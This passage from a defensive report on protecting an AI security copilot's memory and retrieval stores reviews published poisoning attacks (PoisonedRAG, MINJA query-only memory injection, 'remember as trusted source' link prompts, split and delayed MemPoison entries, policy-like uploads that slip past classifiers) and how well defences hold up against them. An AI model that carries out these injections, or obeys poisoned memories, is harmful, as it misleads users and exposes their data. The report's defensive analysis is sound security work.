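MITRE acknowledges that human approval adds overhead and recommends matching the amount of oversight to the consequences of an action. Minor, repetitive tasks may need very little, while those with serious consequences may need approval from several people in different organisations.

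Suppose the copilot proposes 200 conclusions a day, and 20 of them could suppress alerts or change a response. If each review takes six minutes, reviewing all 200 would take 20 hours a day, or two and a half eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the 20 would take two hours. The other 180 stay within their own investigations until they expire, so the copilot will sometimes have to work out the same fact again. A company could relax this restriction by letting investigations share facts that its computer inventory confirms, such as a host's owner.

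The queue is limited to 40 entries, which normally take two days to arrive and about four hours to work through. When it is full, new conclusions stay unverified and the related alerts stay open. Analysts will then see more repeated alerts, but a backlog won't lead the copilot to dismiss real ones.

Runbooks have the strictest rule, but following it takes less time than reviewing memory entries because runbooks rarely change. If two approvers each spent 20 minutes on each of 12 changes a month, approvals would take eight hours a month. Reviewing 20 memory entries a day would take about 60 hours a month.

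Suppose the ingestion service collects threat feed updates every 15 minutes. With the 15-minute check, a new address reaches the copilot after 22.5 minutes on average and 30 at most. If analysts instead approved the feed in two batches a day, 12 hours apart, the average wait would be about six hours, plus the time for the review itself. Firewalls that block malicious addresses should receive the feed directly, so that the delay affects only the copilot's answers.

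| Choice | Reason for a stricter setting | Reason for a looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute check on feed additions | More time to compare them with another feed | Attackers may use an address for only a few hours |
| 24-hour delay on feed removals | A false removal can hide an attack | A business partner listed by mistake stays flagged |
| 30-day expiry for unverified conclusions | Most alerts need a decision much sooner | A long investigation loses its notes |
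| 90-day expiry for approved conclusions | A host may have new software or a new owner | Analysts spend time re-approving stable facts |
| Queue of 40 entries | Reviewers facing a long queue may rush | A major incident could fill it in hours |
| Two approvers for runbooks | An attacker may control one approver's account | A small night shift may not have two |

The 90-day expiry also limits how large the memory can grow. If reviewers approve 15 entries a day and renew none, the approved memory levels off at 1,350 entries. If they renew everything, both the memory and the work of renewal keep growing. Entries should therefore expire by default, and reviewers should have to give a short reason for each renewal.

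These values are starting estimates. After a month, the company should compare them with its own records, especially the time per review and the share of proposals that reviewers reject. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the copilot is accurate or that reviewers have stopped reading the proposals. Adding a few entries known to be false to the queue would help show which.

### What crosswalks can and cannot show

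A crosswalk is a table that links items in one document to related items in another. A company could use one to find support for the settings above, which requires only that the linked items cover related subjects. It could also use one to reuse evidence from one audit in another, but only where the linked items have equivalent requirements, and many don't.

The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a compliance vendor's review of its own data, describes a mistake the vendor calls "topic similarity dressed as evidence transfer". For example, the German cloud security standard C5 has a criterion titled "Access to cloud customer data", which requires a provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data. The title had led to links from access restrictions in eight other frameworks, even though the criterion doesn't restrict access.

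#### OWASP's mappings

The 2026 LLM Top 10 moved its framework links from the individual entries into one appendix. Invicti considers this easier to maintain and cite, because the appendix records which version of each framework it uses. The appendix covers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and AI 600-1 but not SP 800-53, so a team that follows the appendix's links for the vector entry won't reach AC-3 or SI-7. It doesn't cover AISVS either.

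Recording versions matters because a requirement can change while its identifier stays the same. MITRE rewrote ATLAS Memory Hardening but kept its identifier, M0031. OWASP dated its new edition three days after the rewrite, so the appendix probably reflects the earlier text.

A broader mapping, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), covers 25 frameworks, and OWASP presents it as a way to assess gaps in coverage. An earlier description of the package, in pkgstats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, includes a coverage table with a tick wherever a framework has mappings to an OWASP list. Those mappings could be to a write permission, a leak control or a general policy, so a reader has to look beyond the table. That version also used the 2025 LLM Top 10, so its LLM08 is the vector entry rather than Hidden Context Exposure.

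#### Mappings from other organisations

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) suits the copilot better. This MITRE framework uses ATLAS and NIST standards to help organisations identify AI-specific threats and select security controls they can implement against them. But it was published in April 2025, before MITRE added Memory Hardening that October, so a team would have to add the newer memory controls itself.

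A security guide from RAND, a research organisation, includes the control *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*. The control recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that an AI system no longer needs, and links this to LLM Prompt Injection in ATLAS. The link is valid because a purge can remove an injected instruction. But purging doesn't prevent the injection, and encrypting a harmful entry doesn't make it safer if the system can decrypt it. Context Poisoning: Memory would be a closer match.

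Broad categories cause a similar problem. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an online threat map by an individual, mr-akuma, puts RAG, context, memory and embeddings in one row and links them to four OWASP entries, including Sensitive Information Disclosure. Someone looking for a write control could easily follow that link to advice on leaks. The site does tell readers to check that a threat applies before scoring it, and notes that some of its more detailed technique links come from keywords.

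The other linked pages have almost nothing to compare. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* repeats the ATLAS definition, but neither it nor the D3FEND page on the memory technique connects the attack to a defence yet.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings between its AI RMF and other documents that users of the framework have submitted. NIST says that listing a mapping doesn't mean it endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. It requires a mapping to reflect the AI RMF accurately but doesn't set the same condition for the other document, which could be the one with the write control.

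#### Checking a link

A simple test is whether the evidence that would satisfy one requirement would also satisfy the other. A reader might link the requirements in each pair below because of their titles or subjects.

| Pair | What each requires | Evidence that doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's permission and access control; NIST AC-3 | OWASP: keep groups from reaching each other's data. AC-3: enforce all approved permissions | A test showing only that analysts can't read another group's files |
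| OWASP's monitoring and logging; Memory Hardening's auditing | OWASP: keep immutable retrieval logs. ATLAS: audit reads and writes | A complete log of searches |
| ATLAS dataset provenance; ASI06 source attribution | ATLAS: keep the history of a dataset. ASI06: attribute memory updates to their sources | A change history for training data |
| OWASP's integrity audits; NIST SI-7 | OWASP: look for hidden codes and poisoning. SI-7: detect unauthorised changes | A report that every hash matches |

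The last pair is the easiest to confuse, because both use the word "integrity". A poisoned wiki page that arrives through the ingestion service passes an SI-7 check, but a good OWASP audit should catch it. If a database administrator corrects an outdated runbook without approval, the OWASP audit will find nothing wrong with the text, but an SI-7 check should detect the change.

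## Testing the controls against documented attacks

In four of the best-documented poisoning cases, the attackers, or researchers playing that role, used routes the system allowed, such as editing a web page, asking an agent a question, sending a link or uploading a document. This limits how much access control and hashing could have helped. Recording where text came from and restricting how an assistant can use it matter more.

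### How the text got into the stores

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked an index of about 2.7 million texts by adding five texts for each question they targeted. Each text began with the question, which made the search likely to retrieve it, and continued with a passage that GPT-4 wrote to support a wrong answer. The system then gave the wrong answer to 97% of the targeted questions. An attacker doesn't need to read the index or query the model to use this method.

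The researchers put the texts into the index themselves. A real attacker could edit Wikipedia pages, publish web pages that the system collects, or work inside the company.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one text per question. But in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), existing attacks were much less effective on expanded versions of the standard question sets. A 97% success rate is therefore probably close to the best case for an attacker.

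Any user may be able to write to an agent's memory just by querying it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called MINJA on agents that save past queries with their reasoning and reuse them as examples for all users. With a medical agent, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent reasons from that claim and saves the query with its reasoning. The attacker repeats the query, shortening the claim each time, until the memory holds an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B's records. Someone who later asks about A may get B's prescription.

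On average, 98.2% of the attack queries created a malicious record, and 76.8% of victims' later queries produced the attacker's reasoning. The memories started with at most four records, which helped the attacker. On one medical dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of normal queries rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on another medical dataset and with a shopping agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also describes the original test conditions as largely idealised or controlled.

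Microsoft (2026) found companies trying a simpler method on real users. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The links, typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button, open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The senders were legitimate businesses promoting themselves, including a security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts rather than altered memories, and reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

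Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, uploaded documents that looked like compliance policies to a store shared by three report-writing agents. The attacker needed only permission to upload a document. The documents were meant to make the agents include data they should have left out, such as customer or patient identifiers. Of 70 documents, 65 did this and got past the two classifiers the researchers treated as most relevant.

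*The Misattribution Gap* tested four classifiers, and two of them, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, detected nothing. AprielGuard, which its developer trained on memory poisoning, missed the attack at all 508 checkpoints. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the outputs and 14% of the documents on upload. The paper's abstract overstates these results by reporting that all four classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints.

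### What each control could have done

Most entries in this table are inferences from how the attacks work. The later sections give measured results.

| Control | PoisonedRAG | MINJA | Links found by Microsoft | Policy-like upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access control | Only if it covers the source's editors | Yes in the tested design, if each user has a separate memory | No, the write comes from the user's own session | Only if it blocks the uploader |
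| Hashing and signing | No | No | No | No |
| Content filtering | Partly | Partly | Probably, for known phrases | Rarely |
| Provenance, with limits on use | Yes, if outside text can't settle an answer alone | Yes, if other users' records can't steer an answer unreviewed | Only if it records that a link supplied the prompt | Mostly |
| Expiry | No, the attacker can edit the source again | No, the attacker can act just before the victim | Shortens the effect | Shortens the effect |

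Separate memories would make MINJA harder because the attacker would need the victim's account instead of any account. They wouldn't stop it, as Dong and colleagues point out, because an attacker could hijack that account. Approval rules can also fail when the attacker is the one approving. Dong and colleagues' shopping agent saves a record only if the user is satisfied with the result, and in an attack that user is the attacker. This supports the rule in the example copilot's control set that someone outside the investigation must approve a conclusion.

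Hashes fail in all four cases because the system itself writes the false entry, and nobody alters it afterwards. Zou and colleagues tested SHA-256 only as a way to remove identical texts, and attack success didn't change because each poisoned text was different. Hashes and signatures are more useful against attacks such as AgentPoison, which assumes the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory.

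In Microsoft's case, a link fills in the prompt, which arrives as if the user had typed it, so a provenance record that names the user as the source would be wrong. The application should record that the text came from a link and show the user the proposed memory before saving it. Microsoft advises security teams to search email and Teams messages for links that point to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search identifies people who may have clicked, but someone still has to check their saved memories.

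Expiry is too slow to prevent the harm that Ahad and colleagues measured. The safety score in their study fell to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions and was still there at session 20. If the agents ran one session a day, a 30-day expiry would leave the document in full effect for more than three weeks.

### Experiments on retrieval stores

Most published defences for retrieval stores leave the poisoned text in the index and try to neutralise it when a search returns it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) re-tested several of these defences, including TrustRAG, which filters retrieved texts and resolves conflicts between them. The figures below come from different question sets, so they are best compared within a row.

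| Defence | Attacker's answer, without defence | Attacker's answer, with defence | Cost to normal use | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question before searching (Zou and colleagues) | 97% | 87% | Not reported | No |
| Retrieve 50 texts instead of 5 (Zou and colleagues) | 99% | 41% | More computing for every answer | Yes, adding more poisoned texts raised success again |
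| TrustRAG, five poisoned texts (Dahal and Xiong) | 96% | 32% | See below | No |
| TrustRAG, one poisoned text (Dahal and Xiong) | 60% | 60% | The attacker's answer appeared in 12 more of 100 responses when nothing was poisoned | No |

When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer, TrustRAG reduced endorsements from 35 to 11 out of 100 against a single poisoned text. The TrustRAG figures make the defense look useless in this case only because they count any response that contains the attacker's answer, even one that rejects it. Security teams comparing products should therefore ask how each supplier counted successful attacks.

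Detection also depends on the number of poisoned texts. A detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one poisoned text, but none when there were five. The system retrieved only five texts for each question, so the detector may have had no normal texts left to compare the poisoned ones with.

Dahal and Xiong also tried instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With that instruction, the model endorsed the attacker's answer more often, rising from 35% to 61% on one question set and from 42% to 55% on another. A warning in the copilot's system prompt is therefore a poor substitute for keeping outside text away from the runbooks (C).

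Content filters may do well in tests partly because of how researchers build the attacks. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, removed the target question from the start of PoisonedRAG's attack texts and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. An outsider who comments on a ticket has no reason to copy an analyst's future question word for word, so the 76% figure is probably the better guide for the copilot.

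Filters also block clean documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, RAGuard rejected about 10% of them and TrustRAG's first stage rejected about 24%. Of 21 published evaluations they reviewed, 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the setting the defence would use. They also attacked a filter of their own with full knowledge of how it worked. In that test, 97.7% of the poisoned documents got through, and they don't recommend the filter as a defence.

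### Experiments on agent memory and shared stores

Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen queries for MINJA attacks. A prompt written for the medical agent flagged 261 of 270 attack queries against that agent but none of the 225 aimed at the other agents. A general prompt flagged 82 of those 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on one medical dataset. Filters trained for security may do better. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad and colleagues tested four such classifiers on five MINJA-style entries, and all four flagged every entry, although five is a small sample.

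An attacker can also split an attack across several entries so that no single one looks suspicious. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three separate statements: there are two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address. Each sounds harmless, but together they send the agent to the attacker's server. Other entries, such as an instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address, do nothing until a particular task comes up.

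Without a defence, poisoned memories corrupted 55–67% of responses across ten models. Defences that check an entry before saving it, such as consistency checks, stopped many attacks that used a single harmful entry but were much less reliable against split and delayed attacks. A scanner for the copilot's memory (B) would therefore need to check related entries together, and might still miss a delayed instruction.

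Source labels did better on the attack they were built for. Ahad and colleagues marked uploaded documents as external when they entered the store and, before the agents read them, removed instructions about which data fields to include. This blocked the attack in 107 of 110 tests. An earlier defence, FIDES, keeps its labels only for the current session. It lost the relevant label in 101 of 110 tests, and the attack succeeded in all 101, so a label has to stay with the entry in the database.

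If an agent summarises an external document and saves the summary, the new entry counts as internal, as in the copilot's build-server example. An attacker could also reword an instruction so that the removal step misses it. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge both problems but do not solve them.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses the first problem by recording which entries influenced each new memory. A memory derived from an outside source can still help answer questions, but it can't justify a sensitive action such as a payment. In tests on three kinds of attack, signatures and a tamper-evident log alone stopped only the attack modelled on AgentPoison. Adding the derivation record and the restriction on actions stopped all three.

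This is the best experimental support for giving a saved conclusion the lowest trust level of the material behind it, a rule that none of the three bodies directly recommends. But the record of influence is an estimate, and it weakens as an agent summarises its own summaries. In one analysis, allowing five such steps instead of one meant lowering the threshold for distrust from 0.30 to 0.10. A lower threshold will probably also restrict more harmless memories.

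MemLineage's headline result also depends on the test setup. In six banking tests, attacks succeeded all six times without MemLineage and never with it, but the researchers had deliberately made the undefended agent vulnerable. The default attack succeeded against the undefended agent in only one of six tests. The researchers used fixed attacks and did not test attackers who probe the system and adapt, which they left for future work.

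Signature checks on memory alone also miss false content from an agent's tools. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a system that rejects unsigned memories before the model sees them, but false content in a tool's output never goes through that check. The copilot's threat feed would need its own check for the same reason.

Some memory defences appear to have little effect on normal use, at least by the usual measures. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four on ordinary conversations with no attacks. None detectably reduced accuracy, and running all four together made the system process 4.5% more tokens (units of text). But one defence, which judged memories as the agent retrieved them, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. Reviewers who didn't know the results found a good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. Average accuracy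 isn't enough to judge these defences, because a memory wrongly withheld from a security copilot could be the note that a host is compromised.

Ahad and colleagues tested A-MemGuard, a defence that checks memories by consensus, on regulatory material. It blocked eight of ten legitimate documents and missed half of the attacks.

### Controls that still lack tests

Some controls don't need an attack experiment to show that their basic mechanism works. For example, a rule that bars analysts from writing to the database works if the database rejects an insert from an analyst's account. But that doesn't show how much poisoning the rule prevents once attackers turn to sources they can edit. The table lists recommended controls, or settings based on them, that appear to have no published test of how much poisoning they prevent in that situation.

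| Control | Closest evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One ingestion account for an index | AgentPoison, MINJA and PoisonedRAG assume different levels of access | How much poisoning falls when direct writes are impossible |
| Regular hash comparison of a whole index | MemLineage's signatures and log, tested on agent memory | How quickly it finds edits and deletions, and how often it raises false alarms |
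| Expiry of unverified memories | A design in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) with an expiry field | Which period limits harm without losing useful notes |
| Human approval of memories or runbooks | None of the experiments above | How often reviewers catch a plausible false entry |
| Write logs, snapshots and rollback | Lin and colleagues describe them as support for recovery | How much damage remains after a team restores a store |

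Provenance checks have been tested against attacks, but there is no good test of how much they disrupt normal use. Bhowmik's check was supposed to block text that didn't come from the user, but the test conversations didn't record where text came from, and the system treated all of it as the user's. The check never blocked anything, so the lack of disruption in that test is little evidence of how it would affect a copilot that reads tickets all day.

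Two benchmarks could help fill other gaps. *MemSecBench* (2026) follows a poisoned memory from the first write to repair. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether agents that share a memory withhold information from unauthorised people and comply with deletion requests, but its access tests cover only reading.

Rollback also depends on finding the bad entry. Ahad and colleagues removed suspect entries one at a time and reran the agents until the harmful output stopped. This identified the cause in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. The method would suit the copilot if investigators could rerun a past investigation on a copy of the copilot's stores.

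### What the evidence says about deployed systems

A laboratory test can show that an attack route works, and can compare a system with and without a defence under otherwise identical conditions. It can't show how often attackers use the route, because the researchers choose the target and supply the malicious text. Ahad and colleagues wrote their documents to look like ordinary policy, and human raters screened the automatically generated ones for plausibility. Their results therefore show what a careful attacker could achieve against those classifiers, but they don't measure how many everyday attacks the classifiers miss.

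Many of the tests also used models that are no longer current. Newer models may resist some attacks, but assuming so would be risky. GPT-5 had the highest corruption rate of the ten models in *MemPoison*, slightly above those of much smaller models.

Incident reports show what people actually try. Microsoft's findings are good evidence that ordinary companies will manipulate an assistant's memory when free tools make it easy. The findings don't include a success rate, and a search of email links would miss buttons that people click on websites. Microsoft also could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours, so an attack that once worked on a product may have stopped working.

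Later accounts can overstate such evidence. In Microsoft's report, the 31 companies sent the prompts, and nothing indicates that their own systems were poisoned. Ahad and colleagues, however, describe these companies as stuck in a cycle of retraining their models while poisoned memories remain.

Real incidents may also be hard to recognise. When Ahad and colleagues applied a published method for tracing agent failures to 64 poisoning cases, one version identified the model as the cause every time. A company that makes the same mistake would retrain or replace its model, leave the false entry in place, and not report the poisoning.

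A company can get better evidence about its own copilot from the red-team exercise that ATLAS recommends. Testers should compare the stores before and after, as *MemSecBench* does, because an agent's claim that it saved or rejected something doesn't prove what the database contains.
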